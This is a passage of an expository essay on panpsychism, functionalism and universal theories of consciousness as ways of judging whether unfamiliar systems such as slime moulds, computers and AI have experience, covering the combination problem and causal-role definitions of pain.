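# Panpsychism, functionalism and universal theories of consciousness as ways of identifying minds in unfamiliar systems

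## Deciding whether an unfamiliar system has experience

Panpsychism, functionalism and universal theories of consciousness are three approaches to deciding which things have conscious experience. Philosophers and scientists have mostly asked this question about people and animals with brains, but it also applies to a plant, a clump of cells, a nation, a computer or an alien, where the familiar ways of answering it may not work. Panpsychists hold that experience, or something like it, is a fundamental and widespread feature of the physical world. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. A universal theory would provide a rule for telling, from a full description of how any physical system works, whether that system has experience.

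The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* illustrates the difficulty. In its feeding stage, it is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons, and it forms a network of tubes that can grow to 900 square centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment in which Nakagaki and colleagues spread the organism through a maze connecting two food sources. The cell gradually withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube remained along the shortest path.

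Biologists have a fair idea of how the cell finds the shortest route. It behaves as a mass of tiny regions that expand and contract rhythmically, using the same contractile mechanism as human muscle. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby and makes the cell more fluid there, so its contents flow towards the food. Neighbouring regions synchronise, and waves of contraction travel outwards. Tubes aligned with the waves receive more flow and thicken, while tubes that lie across them receive less and decay. The shortest route survives because it can carry the most flow.

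That explanation doesn't mention feeling. This doesn't settle the matter, because an explanation of how a person walks through a maze wouldn't mention feeling either if it described only firing neurons. What would show whether the slime mould feels anything when it reaches food?

### Experience, intelligence and subjects

"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that system. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's definition by example, in which experience is the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. The positive examples include sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative examples include the release of growth hormone and the brain's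 reaction to an image masked so that the viewer never notices it. Muehlhauser adds a case from his teens, when he would twist an ankle during a game and feel the pain only when play stopped. The pain was an experience, but the earlier processing of the injury probably was not.

The definition identifies a topic without settling which things have experience. Muehlhauser himself notes that people dispute the examples of things that lack it. A rock is the natural example, but panpsychists reject it.

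People confuse other senses of "conscious" with there being something it is like to be a system. The word can mean awake, self-aware, or merely able to sense and respond to surroundings, and the slime mould is plainly conscious in that last sense. Some writers also use it for information that a system can use in reasoning, report and action, which philosophers call access consciousness.

Intelligence by itself does not show that a system has experience. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes consciousness from cognition because thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously. Solving a maze is therefore evidence of problem-solving, but treating it as evidence of feeling requires a further premise. Consciousness can also be present without any behavioural signs, as in complete locked-in syndrome, an example given by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) in *From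 cacophony to hierarchy*.

Another question is how many subjects, or individual things that have experiences, a system contains. Fragments cut from a slime mould reorganize themselves within minutes into independent clones, and separate slime moulds can fuse. If a slime mould feels anything, cutting it might turn one subject into two, or each pulsing region might have been a subject all along. The same question arises for human bodies. Muehlhauser asks whether each hemisphere in a split-brain patient might matter morally in its own right, and he asks the same about the gut's nervous system, which would keep running digestion if a surgeon severed its main connection to the brain.

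### Why the usual evidence does not carry over

Researchers study human experience through people's reports and the brain activity that accompanies it, known as the neural correlates of consciousness. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, stress that nobody measures experience directly. Researchers infer it from behaviour, including speech, or from brain images that they have already matched to people's reports. Brain images are therefore evidence about experience because people have described what they felt while being scanned. The slime mould has no brain to scan, and it cannot give the reports that researchers would need to interpret some other measurement.

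The absence of a known correlate is also very weak evidence that a system lacks experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that certain neural mechanisms might let researchers reliably infer experience in healthy adults, even though a differently built system could support a similar experience by other means. AI systems, by contrast, may show familiar signs of experience without having any. Developers train these systems to reproduce human conversation, and Chandaria and colleagues note that a system built to produce human-like reports will produce them whether or not the corresponding states are present.

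One could instead reason outwards from known cases. This works fairly well among mammals, whose brains share structures by common descent, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) observes that it becomes much harder as physical organization diverges. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) treats the known cases as "anchor points". An alien brain made of biological neurons and wired much like a human one would be close to the human anchor in its potential for consciousness, but whether it was actually conscious would depend on which theory is right. The slime mould is far from any anchor. How far is open to dispute, since theories of consciousness differ on which similarities count.

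Muehlhauser calls the general problem the distribution question and finds that people commonly answer it in three ways: they apply a theory of consciousness, tally features that intuitively suggest consciousness, or argue that a single feature, such as a neocortex, is necessary or sufficient. The last two strategies usually start from creatures already thought to be conscious, so judging something as remote as a slime mould depends mostly on theory. This is a problem because Muehlhauser found no existing theory satisfying and relied mainly on the other two strategies.

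Theories drawn from humans also face what the philosopher Henry Shevlin described in 2021 as the specificity problem, which is how to decide how precisely another system must match a mechanism known from humans before it counts as having that mechanism. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information is conscious when a system broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once, which in people include speech, planning and memory. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, has described consciousness as brain-wide sharing of information, but he has also called reportability a key feature of conscious states. A slime mould's waves of contraction carry information about food to distant parts of the cell. These waves might qualify if system-wide sharing is enough, but not if the receiving processes must include anything like planning or report. Evidence from humans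 cannot show which reading is correct, because the sharing and the reporting systems occur together in humans.

There may be no fact about whether some unfamiliar systems have experience. *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) points out that broadcasting is all-or-nothing in the human brain, where activity either crosses a threshold or does not, but that the systems that receive a broadcast in other species resemble the human ones to varying degrees. Jonathan Birch argues that on one form of materialism the concept of experience does not pick out a single property. Several properties occur together in fully conscious humans but often occur separately in other animals, so for some animals there may be no definite answer. However, *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* maintains that future science is unlikely to persuade anyone that there are no facts about experience beyond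 healthy human adults.

### What the three approaches answer

Panpsychism is chiefly a view about what experience is. If experience is a basic feature of the physical world, then it, or something like it, is present in the matter of the slime mould. That leaves open whether the cell as a whole feels anything. To decide whether the slime mould is a single subject, panpsychists need to explain how small experiences or subjects could combine into a larger subject, which is known as the combination problem.

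Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Pain, for instance, might be the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to distress and a wish to get away. This definition doesn't require neurons, so a slime mould would have pain if one of its states played that role. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Besides global workspace theory, a prominent functionalist proposal is higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state.

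Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, say a universal theory should be able to determine, for any fully described dynamical system, whether it is conscious, without relying on an observer's interpretation. Their leading example is integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies experience with a system's irreducible cause-effect structure. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, challenges the assumption that research should work towards a general theory.

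Chandaria and colleagues use a distinction that helps to show how these aims differ. The hard problem, which David Chalmers named, is to explain what experience fundamentally is and why there is any. The mapping problem is to work out which organization goes with which experience. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons have experience has taken a position on the hard problem, but must still solve the mapping problem to know which arrangements of matter have a rich, unified experience of the human sort. Global workspace theory and its rivals are proposed answers to the mapping problem, and universality is a standard that such an answer could meet or fail.

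A panpsychist could therefore combine the approaches, using a workspace theory to identify the systems with rich experience. Kanai and Fujisawa believe that functionalist theories would become universal if their proponents defined terms such as "global workspace" with mathematical precision. They also argue that a universal theory need not be panpsychist, since a rule that applies to everything can still imply that most things are not conscious.

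Panpsychists can accept a functionalist mapping between functional roles and experiences, but not the stronger claim that having an experience is nothing more than playing the right role. That claim is also an answer to the hard problem, and it leaves no room for experience as a basic ingredient of matter.

Setting the hard problem aside also limits the inquiry. Chandaria and colleagues must assume a lawlike relation between organization and experience that investigators could discover. They therefore set aside two views without calling them false: that experiences have no effects and so leave no evidence, and that whether something is a subject is a brute fact. They also consider only experience with some content, however simple, which excludes a rock's supposed bare experience. This is sensible for assessing machines, which is their purpose, but it leaves out much of what panpsychists claim.

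### Forms of neurocentrism

Rouleau and Levin object to a "neuro-centric and anthropo-centric paradigm". Among other things, they complain that scientists call it learning when an animal changes its responses with experience, but call a quantitatively indistinguishable process in a slime mould mere adaptation. Neurocentrism here means treating brains or neurons as privileged in a theory of mind without arguing that they are, so someone who does argue for it may be wrong but is not neurocentric. The term covers several faults, which can be provisionally divided into material, conceptual and evidential forms, though none of these authors divides them in quite this way.

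The material form of neurocentrism assumes that only neurons or living tissue can support experience. Starting from this assumption rules out computers without argument, and the stricter version, which requires neurons, also rules out slime moulds. The view is worth considering if it is argued for rather than assumed. Block, for example, has argued that experience may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out mental functions in humans as well as on the functions themselves.

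The conceptual form of the problem arises when a theory's terms are defined only for brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* mainly asks how neural properties might explain when a state is conscious. That is a reasonable question for neuroscientists, but an answer in neural terms gives an investigator nothing to look for in a system without neurons. The problem can arise even if the theorist doesn't believe that neurons are essential. Kanai and Fujisawa find it in the neuronal version of global workspace theory, whose key concepts still haven't been defined in a way that applies outside brains.

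Evidential neurocentrism concerns how theories are tested. Chandaria and colleagues remark that the theories behind their indicators were calibrated almost entirely on humans and other mammals. A theory can have this form of neurocentrism without the material or conceptual forms. IIT, for example, applies in principle to any system with discrete states, but researchers can compare its results with a subject's report only in humans. Evidential neurocentrism is also the hardest form to escape. Rouleau and Levin want scientists to apply the same behavioural standards to every system, whatever it is made of, which would remove the material bias. But they concede that any inference to a mind rests on some analogy with human behaviour.

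### Requirements for a good tool

A tool for identifying minds should give a verdict on unfamiliar systems, including those without a cortex. The verdict can be a yes or no, a probability, which Chandaria and colleagues produce with a five-level framework, or a reasoned finding that there is no fact of the matter.

A tool for detecting experience should also mark where one subject ends and another begins. Kanai and Fujisawa require a theory of consciousness to identify which neurons in a brain realize experience and which do not. For the slime mould, the candidates include the whole cell, each contracting region, and perhaps the cell together with its slime trail, which it uses as an external memory of where it has been. The tool would need to choose among these candidates as well as detect experience somewhere in the dish.

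Others should be able to check the reasons for a verdict. Two investigators with the same description of the slime mould should reach the same result, and they should be able to say what evidence would count against the rule they used.

Finally, the tool should not assume the answer. A rule can easily break this requirement while still giving a verdict. The rule that only brains have experience gives a quick answer for every object, but it excludes the slime mould before anyone has examined it. A rule that grants experience to all matter by definition has the same fault, even though it does not favour brains.

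## Panpsychism and the question of which things are subjects

Panpsychists usually argue that matter is conscious rather than defining it that way. In their view, physicists leave something out when they describe matter, and experience is the best candidate for what is missing. Present defenders attribute only extremely basic experience to electrons, and no thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* notes that critics caricature the view as the claim that electrons have hopes and dreams.

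### The case for experience in matter

Physicists characterize mass by how massive things attract one another and resist acceleration, and charge by attraction and repulsion. Goff, in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, says that this tells us what mass and charge do but not what they are. Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out the gap in 1927, and panpsychists propose to fill it with experience. Philosophers call their reasoning the intrinsic-nature argument:

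1. Physics covers only the structure and behaviour of matter.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, which is a way that it is in itself.
3. Experience is the only intrinsic nature that anyone knows, and some of the matter in brains has it.
4. It is simplest to suppose that the rest of matter has an intrinsic nature of the same kind.

Physicalists, who believe that the facts of physical science are enough to account for experience, can dispute each step. They can answer the claim about physics by saying that "mass" already refers to whatever underlies the behaviour, even if physicists identify it only by its effects. This reply helps them little, because the underlying property still lacks a description.

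Dispositional essentialists deny that matter needs an intrinsic nature. They think we fully describe an electron when we list what it is disposed to do, such as repel other electrons and attract positrons. Panpsychists reply that this leads to a regress. We understand flammability because we know what burning is, but if burning were only a disposition to produce something else, and that were only a further disposition, and so on, we would never learn what any of them was. A physicalist might answer that we can understand a network of dispositions as a whole. Goff argues that even if a world of pure dispositions is coherent, we should still ask which view explains more, so his case does not rest on the regress.

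The claim that experience is the only known intrinsic nature assumes that introspection shows us what a brain state is in itself, which many physicalists deny. Derk Pereboom has also suggested that later thinkers may come up with a different candidate. The argument from simplicity generalizes from brains, which are a tiny and unusual sample of matter. They differ from rocks in their organization, which a physicalist will say is what matters. Panpsychists answer that organization is more structure, and that they were asking what has the structure.

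A separate argument starts from the difficulty of explaining how matter without experience could produce it. Thomas Nagel's 1979 version has four premises: living things consist wholly of matter, and any matter could become part of one; mental states are real properties of living things; all the properties of an organism follow intelligibly from those of its parts; and mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical properties alone. Nagel concluded that basic matter must have non-physical properties that imply mental states when they combine in the right way.

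Physicalists accept that living things are made of ordinary matter, and only eliminativists deny that experience is real. They mostly dispute the other two premises. Functionalists say that mental states follow from physical properties, because explaining what a state does explains the state. Other physicalists admit that nobody can deduce experience from physics, but say this is because we have two very different ways of thinking about a single property. They think experience is physical even though the connection will never look intelligible to us, so they also reject the demand for intelligibility.

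Galen Strawson pressed the demand harder in 2006, in an argument set out in Turausky's *Contemporary Panpsychism*. People often compare the emergence of experience with that of liquidity, which no single water molecule has. Strawson accepts that liquidity emerges but finds nothing mysterious in it, because molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid, and we can describe both in terms of shape, size, mass, charge and motion. He argues that no such shared vocabulary connects experience with wholly non-experiential matter, and compares the supposed emergence of experience to getting things in space out of things that are not in space at all. His critics reply that a shared vocabulary might exist even though nobody has found it yet.

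Panpsychism also offers a way round a problem for dualists, who treat experience as separate from the physical world. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, separate experiences have nothing left to cause in the physical world. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016), takes up his earlier argument that panpsychism could have the advantages of both materialism and dualism. If experience is what mass and charge are in themselves, it has effects whenever they do. The view appeals most to people who already find both physicalism and dualism unsatisfactory. A physicalist who attributes the gap between physical processes and experience to our concepts has much less reason to accept it.

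### Varieties of panpsychism

Constitutive panpsychists hold that a person's experience consists in the experiences of her smallest parts, in the way that a party consists in people dancing and drinking. Nothing is needed beyond the parts and a suitable arrangement of them. On this view, a rock's particles have experience too, but the rock itself is a subject only if they are arranged in a way that makes up a larger subject.

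Emergent panpsychists think that the experiences of a person's particles bring about a new experience, her own, under a law of nature. In one version, the particles go on having their own experiences alongside hers. In another, which William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch have defended independently, the small subjects fuse into the large one and cease to exist. A rock would presumably be many small subjects that have never fused, unless the law also applied to rocks.

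This view shares dualism's problem with causation, because a new experience makes no difference to what the body does if the particles already determine it. David Papineau argues that neuroscience and cell biology show no sign of the new causal powers one would expect. Goff replies that the evidence may show only that physical events have physical causes, and that an emergent state of a whole brain could be one of those causes.

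Panprotopsychists think that matter has properties that are not experiences but that together make up experiences. Someone who fully grasped these properties could deduce the experiences from them. On this view, a person has experience although none of her particles does, and a rock may contain no experience at all. Nagel's argument supports panprotopsychism and panpsychism equally well. Sam Coleman defends a version in which matter has qualities, such as redness, that are not experienced until a system becomes aware of them. He gives a functional account of awareness, so causal role determines which things are subjects, even though the qualities themselves are basic.

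Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious, and constitutive cosmopsychists derive human minds from it. On this view, a rock is part of a conscious universe but need not be a subject itself. Goff has recently combined this approach with emergence. He proposes that new laws of nature produce subjects such as human beings, while the qualities of their experiences come from more basic qualities without any further law.

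Someone can accept panpsychism in any of these forms and still not know whether a rock is a subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a panpsychist need only hold that the rock's fundamental parts have experience. Similarly, each person in a crowd has a mind, but it does not follow that the crowd has one. A table raises the further question of which collections of particles are subjects, since its top, its legs, and the table together with the floor are all collections of the same sorts of particle.

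*What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* points out that a person's credence in panpsychism should not be a lower bound on her credence that AI systems are conscious. She could consistently be 90 per cent confident that electrons have experience and 1 per cent confident that a laptop is a subject.

### The combination problem

William James gave the classic statement of the difficulty in 1890. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence and having each think of his word as hard as he can. However close together the men stand, James argued, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence, and neither is the group. Likewise, if we pack a hundred feelings together, each remains what it was, and a feeling belonging to the group would be a hundred-and-first feeling and an entirely new fact.

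James had a more general reason for saying this. He thought that no collection of things really adds up to a further thing. On his view, water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position. Chalmers observes that few philosophers now accept such a sweeping claim. Many still think that minds are a special case, because it is hard to see how subjects could make up a subject, though easy to see how bricks make up a house. Coleman argues that subjects cannot combine in this way. My point of view includes the fact that I am having these experiences and no others, and yours includes the same fact about different experiences. A mind made from both would have to have only my experiences and also only yours.

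Chalmers turns the worry into an argument against constitutive panpsychism, modeled on a well-known argument against physicalism. In this argument, PP stands for all the truths about fundamental physics and the experiences of fundamental things, and Q is the truth that some larger thing is conscious.

1. PP & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If PP & ¬Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If PP & ¬Q is possible, constitutive panpsychism is false.

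The first premise describes a world that is exactly like ours, including the feelings of every electron, except that no person feels anything. The last premise holds because, if a person's experience consisted in the experiences of her particles, the facts about the particles would fix the facts about her. Many panpsychists rejected physicalism because they could conceive of a physical duplicate of a person without experience, so they cannot easily object to this form of argument. They can still doubt the first premise, since nobody knows what the experiences of electrons are like. Goff adds that the gap may be narrower here than in the physicalist's case, because there is experience on both sides of it.

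Even if subjects can combine, panpsychists must also explain how their experiences combine. Physicists recognize only a handful of fundamental properties, so if each has its own quality, it is unclear how so few qualities yield every colour, sound, smell and taste. Chalmers calls this the palette problem. He thinks structure poses a more serious difficulty. If the structure of small experiences matches that of microphysics, and small structures make up large ones, a person's experience ought to be structured like her brain, but a visual field doesn't seem to have anything like the structure of a mass of cells.

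Perhaps the most direct difficulty for identifying minds is what Gregg Rosenberg called the boundary problem, which is to explain why an experience has limits. My experience doesn't include yours, and apparently doesn't include whatever the chair under me may feel. Chalmers says a full solution must deal with subjects, qualities and structure together, and warns that separate solutions may not be compatible.

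Some panpsychists avoid the combination problem by identifying a person with one fundamental thing. If that thing is a quark in the brain, then other quarks, being physically alike, should have the same rich experience, and it is unclear what would happen to the person if her quark disappeared. An entangled quantum system is a better candidate because physicists can treat it as a single fundamental whole, but the brain does not seem to sustain the stable, large-scale entanglement this would require. Cosmopsychists also avoid the combination problem, but they must explain how one large subject gives rise to many small ones, since a conscious universe with no conscious parts seems conceivable.

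### Rules for picking out subjects

Charles Hartshorne, who developed Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy in the twentieth century, distinguished compound individuals from aggregates. A compound individual, such as an animal, feels as one thing, while in an aggregate, such as a rock, only the members feel. The distinction derives from Whitehead's account of matter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Whitehead thought that the tiny mental activities of the parts interfere with one another and average out in lifeless matter, but that in a living body the parts coordinate and their activities have a combined effect.

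This gives the answers most people expect, but those answers depend heavily on what "coordination" means. A slime mould coordinates its regions well enough to find the shortest path through a maze. Engineers also design computer chips so that small electrical differences do not average out. Unless Hartshorne's followers restrict the rule to living things, they need to say which kinds of coordination count, and why coordinated parts should share a point of view instead of just working together.

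Philip Goff, who also defends cosmopsychism, has proposed that small subjects make up a larger one when they stand in a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding. In his paper on the proposal, Goff treats the summing of subjects as the central combination problem. On this proposal, an organism or a rock is a subject if the right particles in it are bonded, so the rule can't settle either case until someone says what the relation is.

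Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller suggest that the relation that bonds small subjects into a larger one is co-consciousness, which holds between two experiences that someone has together, such as seeing a cat and hearing it purr. We at least know this relation from our own case. But Chalmers points out that it seems to be transitive, so that if A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, then A is co-conscious with C. If co-consciousness underlies the spatial or causal relations that physicists describe, which connect everything, then the universe would contain one gigantic subject, and neither a rock nor an organism would be a subject in its own right. If co-consciousness is not transitive, there may be a separate small subject for every bonded pair, and still no human-sized one.

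One could also reply that the bonding relation is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* questions this reply because, if we know nothing about the relation, it might equally produce a conscious whole from parts that have no experience. The argument from emergence would then give us no reason to attribute experience to the parts, though the intrinsic-nature argument would survive. Siddharth (2021), in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, criticizes Goff's and Miller's versions of the bonding proposal.

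Luke Roelofs thinks that combination is very widespread and needs no special bond. Suppose an office chair has a 20-pound base and a 20-pound seat. The chair's 40 pounds just are the weight of its parts, so adding the two together to get 80 would count the same weight twice. Roelofs suggests that a whole may share the experiences of its parts in the same way. If whatever has experiences is a subject, then an organism and a rock are both subjects, and so are the left half of the organism and the organism together with its chair.

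Roelofs's rule gives clear answers about which things are subjects, but it means we learn much less about a thing from knowing that it is a subject. The question about the rock would be whether its experience has any of the unity and structure of a person's, not whether it has experience at all. The sharing of experiences between parts and wholes does not answer that question. The rule also conflicts with the idea that a small subject could exist without any larger one. Someone who finds that idea compelling will conclude that wholes do not always share the experiences of their parts.

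Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler propose that the missing relation is shared resonance. Physical things oscillate, and on Hunt and Schooler's theory, small conscious things combine when they oscillate together in a way that lets them exchange more information, faster. An animal whose brain cells synchronize their electrical rhythms is a good candidate for a single subject. The atoms in a rock vibrate too, but they do not exchange information as richly as the theory requires, so the rock would be an aggregate.

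This rule is the easiest to apply to an unfamiliar system. Neighbouring regions of the slime mould synchronize their pulses, which makes the whole cell a plausible subject. But synchrony is also common in things that few people would count as subjects. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can fall into step by passing small movements through the wood. A defender of the rule can exclude the clocks by requiring a certain speed or quantity of information, but the hard cases then depend on where that threshold is set, which panpsychism does not specify.

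### Digital computers and scrambled experience

In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* (2022), Arvan and Maley try to reach a conclusion about computer consciousness without first solving the combination problem. They argue that if constitutive panpsychism about particles is true, a digital computer may be incapable of coherent experience, however closely it behaves like a person.

They begin with two ways of representing a quantity. An analog device represents a larger quantity with more of something, as a thermometer does with a taller column of liquid. The change need not be smooth. A fuel gauge with a row of lit segments is analog because less fuel means fewer lit segments. A digital device uses numerals. A computer stores the number 436 as the string 110110100, with one voltage for each 1 and another for each 0, and a larger number need not involve more of any physical quantity.

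Arvan and Maley then point to evidence that brains are at least partly analog. As a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster and we experience a louder sound. If our experience is built from the experiences that go with physical magnitudes, they reason, the brain must combine those magnitudes in a way that preserves the pattern. A digital computer doesn't do this. Suppose that five volts went with an experience of red and zero volts with an experience of green. A computer representing a shade of blue would then contain a jumble of red and green experiences, which they compare to static on an old television. More voltage levels would not help. In a decimal machine storing 828, eight volts would stand for eight hundred in one place and eight in another.

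Arvan and Maley conclude, conditionally, that experience would be scrambled, not absent. Arvan goes further in a popular article, the John Templeton Foundation's *Can Digital Computers Ever Achieve Consciousness*, where he writes that digital people "would experience nothing". The paper's argument does not support that claim. It also leaves open whether the jumble of red and green would belong to a single confused subject the size of the computer or be spread across a great many tiny subjects with one colour each. Arvan and Maley have no rule for combining subjects, so they cannot say which.

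The argument also relies on a contrast between brains and computers that is less sharp than it appears. A firing rate is a count of brief electrical pulses over time, not a fundamental magnitude like mass or charge, and the pulses of a single neuron are fairly uniform. Arvan and Maley note that the shape of a pulse and the surrounding electric field can vary by degrees, but their clearest example is the firing rate. If a large-scale pattern of pulses can represent loudness in a brain, a large-scale pattern of voltages might do so in a computer. A programmer could represent brightness by the number of memory cells switched on, which would be analog by the fuel-gauge standard even though every cell is digital. Arvan and Maley accept that an AI restructured to be analog might escape their conclusion. Their objection therefore applies to a way of encoding quantities that ordinary computers use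 but that digital parts do not require.

Other panpsychists could reply that combination depends on more than the magnitudes present. Chalmers allows that a person's experience might depend partly on causal or structural relations among the small experiences. If so, we can't infer a jumbled experience from a list of voltages, any more than we could infer what someone sees from a list of the charges in her brain. The preprint *Non-analogical panpsychism* also challenges Arvan and Maley, and identifies their distinction between analog and non-analog and their definition of coherent experience as points on which their reasoning depends.

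People who are not panpsychists can also have doubts about digital machines. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a view on which consciousness involves analog computation that a digital system can emulate but not carry out. Someone could hold this view and still think that the right computation is enough for experience. Arvan and Maley concede that a functionalist might reach their conclusion this way, though they think only panpsychism about particles gives clear grounds for it. Their argument is best read as a reason for a panpsychist not to assume that a computer that functions like a brain has experience like a person's. It depends too heavily on an unsolved problem to rule such experience out.

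### How far panpsychism avoids neurocentrism

Panpsychists avoid the material form of neurocentrism better than most theorists, because if electrons have experience, neurons cannot be the only things that do. However, they can still favor familiar materials when deciding which larger things are subjects. Turausky notes that some views in the panpsychist family limit experience to biological systems, or to systems that process information. Arvan and Maley also leave open that only the materials and processes of human and animal brains can combine small experiences coherently.

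The panpsychist concepts of bonding, sharing and resonance don't come from neuroscience, so they could all apply to things without neurons. But bonding is so thinly defined that an investigator wouldn't know what to look for in a slime mould, or even in a brain.

Panpsychists do not avoid evidential neurocentrism. The intrinsic-nature argument holds that we know what matter is like in itself only in the case of brains, and generalises from brains to all other matter. Brains are also the test for any rule of combination, which must imply that a waking person is one subject rather than billions. A rule could pass that test and still be wrong about slime moulds, and it is unclear, for panpsychists and their rivals alike, whether anyone could find out.

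Before panpsychists can identify a mind, they need a rule for determining which collections of matter form a single subject and where each subject ends. They also need an answer to what Chandaria and colleagues call the mapping problem. Functionalist theories and integrated information theory (whose relation to panpsychism is disputed) both offer an answer, but a panpsychist who borrows from either also takes on its problems.

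## Functionalism and attribution by causal role

Unlike panpsychists, functionalists describe the causal role of a state such as pain, so an investigator can look for a state with that role in an unfamiliar system. It is hard to say how much of the role a state must fill to count as pain.

### The case for causal roles

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argued against the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Such a state would have to occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and in any alien that can feel pain, but never in a creature that cannot. Putnam conceded that such a state might exist, because evolution could have produced the same chemistry of pain more than once, just as it produced eyes with nearly the same structure separately in octopuses and mammals. But the view also required a shared physical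 state for every other mental state, and he thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in an octopus and a mammal.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as an automaton with a table that gives the probability of each possible next state and movement, given its current state and sensory inputs. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so creatures built from different materials can have the same table and the same kind of pain. Putnam thought that the table of any creature capable of pain would have to include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. He thought the creature would also need sensors that normally signal damage, and a strong preference against receiving those signals.

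Putnam's main evidence was the way we already judge other species. We decide that an animal is thirsty or in pain from its behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organization than of similar chemistry. Putnam admitted that part of the similarity comes from our method, since we wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking. This matters more for experience than for thirst considered as a drive. If we identify pain in other species by its role, every state we call pain will have that role, whether or not it feels like pain. Putnam also assumed that octopuses feel pain, which someone who doubts functionalism might not accept.

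David Lewis came to a similar view by analysing what mental words mean. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) defined a mental state as the occupant of a causal role. For Putnam, being in pain is having some state that fills the role, whereas for Lewis, pain is the state that fills it, which in humans is presumably a state of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that he was reconciling functionalism with the identity theory, which equates mental states with physical ones, and that he called his own view an identity theory.

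Lewis illustrated attribution by causal role in 1980 with two imaginary characters. A Martian has a hydraulic mind, and when something hurts him, cavities in his feet inflate. The inflation plays the causal role in him that pain plays in us, so he is in pain. A madman has the same brain state as other people in pain, but in him it has strange causes and effects, and he has no inclination to stop it. Lewis wanted to count the madman as being in pain too, so he classified a state by the role it typically plays in an appropriate population, which for the madman is the human species.

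Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) that Lewis's account makes pain depend on things outside the sufferer. Suppose a man's brain state plays the role of hunger in him but the role of pain in nearly everyone else. Lewis would say he is in pain. If everyone else died, the man would no longer be exceptional, and his pain could turn into hunger without any change inside him. Lewis's account is also hard to apply to unfamiliar systems, because a one-of-a-kind robot may have no population to set the standard. Functionalists can avoid both difficulties by looking only at the system's own organization, but then they must deny that the man is in pain.

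Critics often say that a definition by causal role leaves out how pain feels. Lewis (1983), in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, and who seems to lack information that no functional description could supply. Lewis denies that such information exists. He thinks that tasting Vegemite gives a person abilities, such as recognizing the taste, imagining it, and predicting whether she would want more. He also says that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels.

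This reply will satisfy only someone who already thinks that role and feeling cannot be separated. Some medical evidence suggests that they can. After frontal lobotomies, patients typically reported that they still had pains but that the pains no longer bothered them. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block suggests on this basis that each pain may combine a feeling with a functional state. A functionalist can answer that these patients kept much of the role as well as the feeling, since they could still recognize a pinprick as sharp and report the pain.

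### A small definition of pain

Definitions by causal role can look circular. If pain is partly what causes distress, and distress is partly what pain causes, we seem to need one mental word to define the other. Functionalists solve this with a technique adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They write down a theory that uses the mental words and then replace each of those words with a variable. Here is a very small theory of pain:

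Damage to a creature's body causes pain, which makes the creature pull away and causes distress. The distress makes it later avoid the place where it was hurt.

Replacing "pain" with F₁ and "distress" with F₂ gives this definition:

x is in pain ⟺ ∃F₁∃F₂ (damage to x's body causes F₁ & F₁ causes x to pull away & F₁ causes F₂ & F₂ causes x to avoid the place later & x is in F₁)

In words, x is in pain if it has two states related in this way to damage, behaviour and each other, and x is in the one that damage causes. The definition no longer contains any mental words, as long as "pull away" and "avoid" refer only to movements.

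A person who steps on a nail satisfies the definition. Her F₁ and F₂ are two patterns of activity in her nervous system. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, so its F₁ may be spread out in a way that has no human counterpart. By the definition, the octopus is still in pain if two states connected in the right way cause it to pull back its injured arm and later avoid the spot.

A wheeled robot could satisfy every clause with two bits of memory serving as F₁ and F₂. When the robot's casing cracks, a sensor switches on the first bit, which reverses the wheels and switches on the second. The second bit makes the navigation program mark that part of the floor as off limits. Block makes the same point about a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recording of "ouch".

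The robot at least has states with the required causes and effects. Muehlhauser discusses the test case of a short program that only keeps increasing a variable called "my_pain". Under the small definition, the program is not in pain, whatever the variable is called, because damage doesn't cause the variable to rise and the variable doesn't cause any avoidance.

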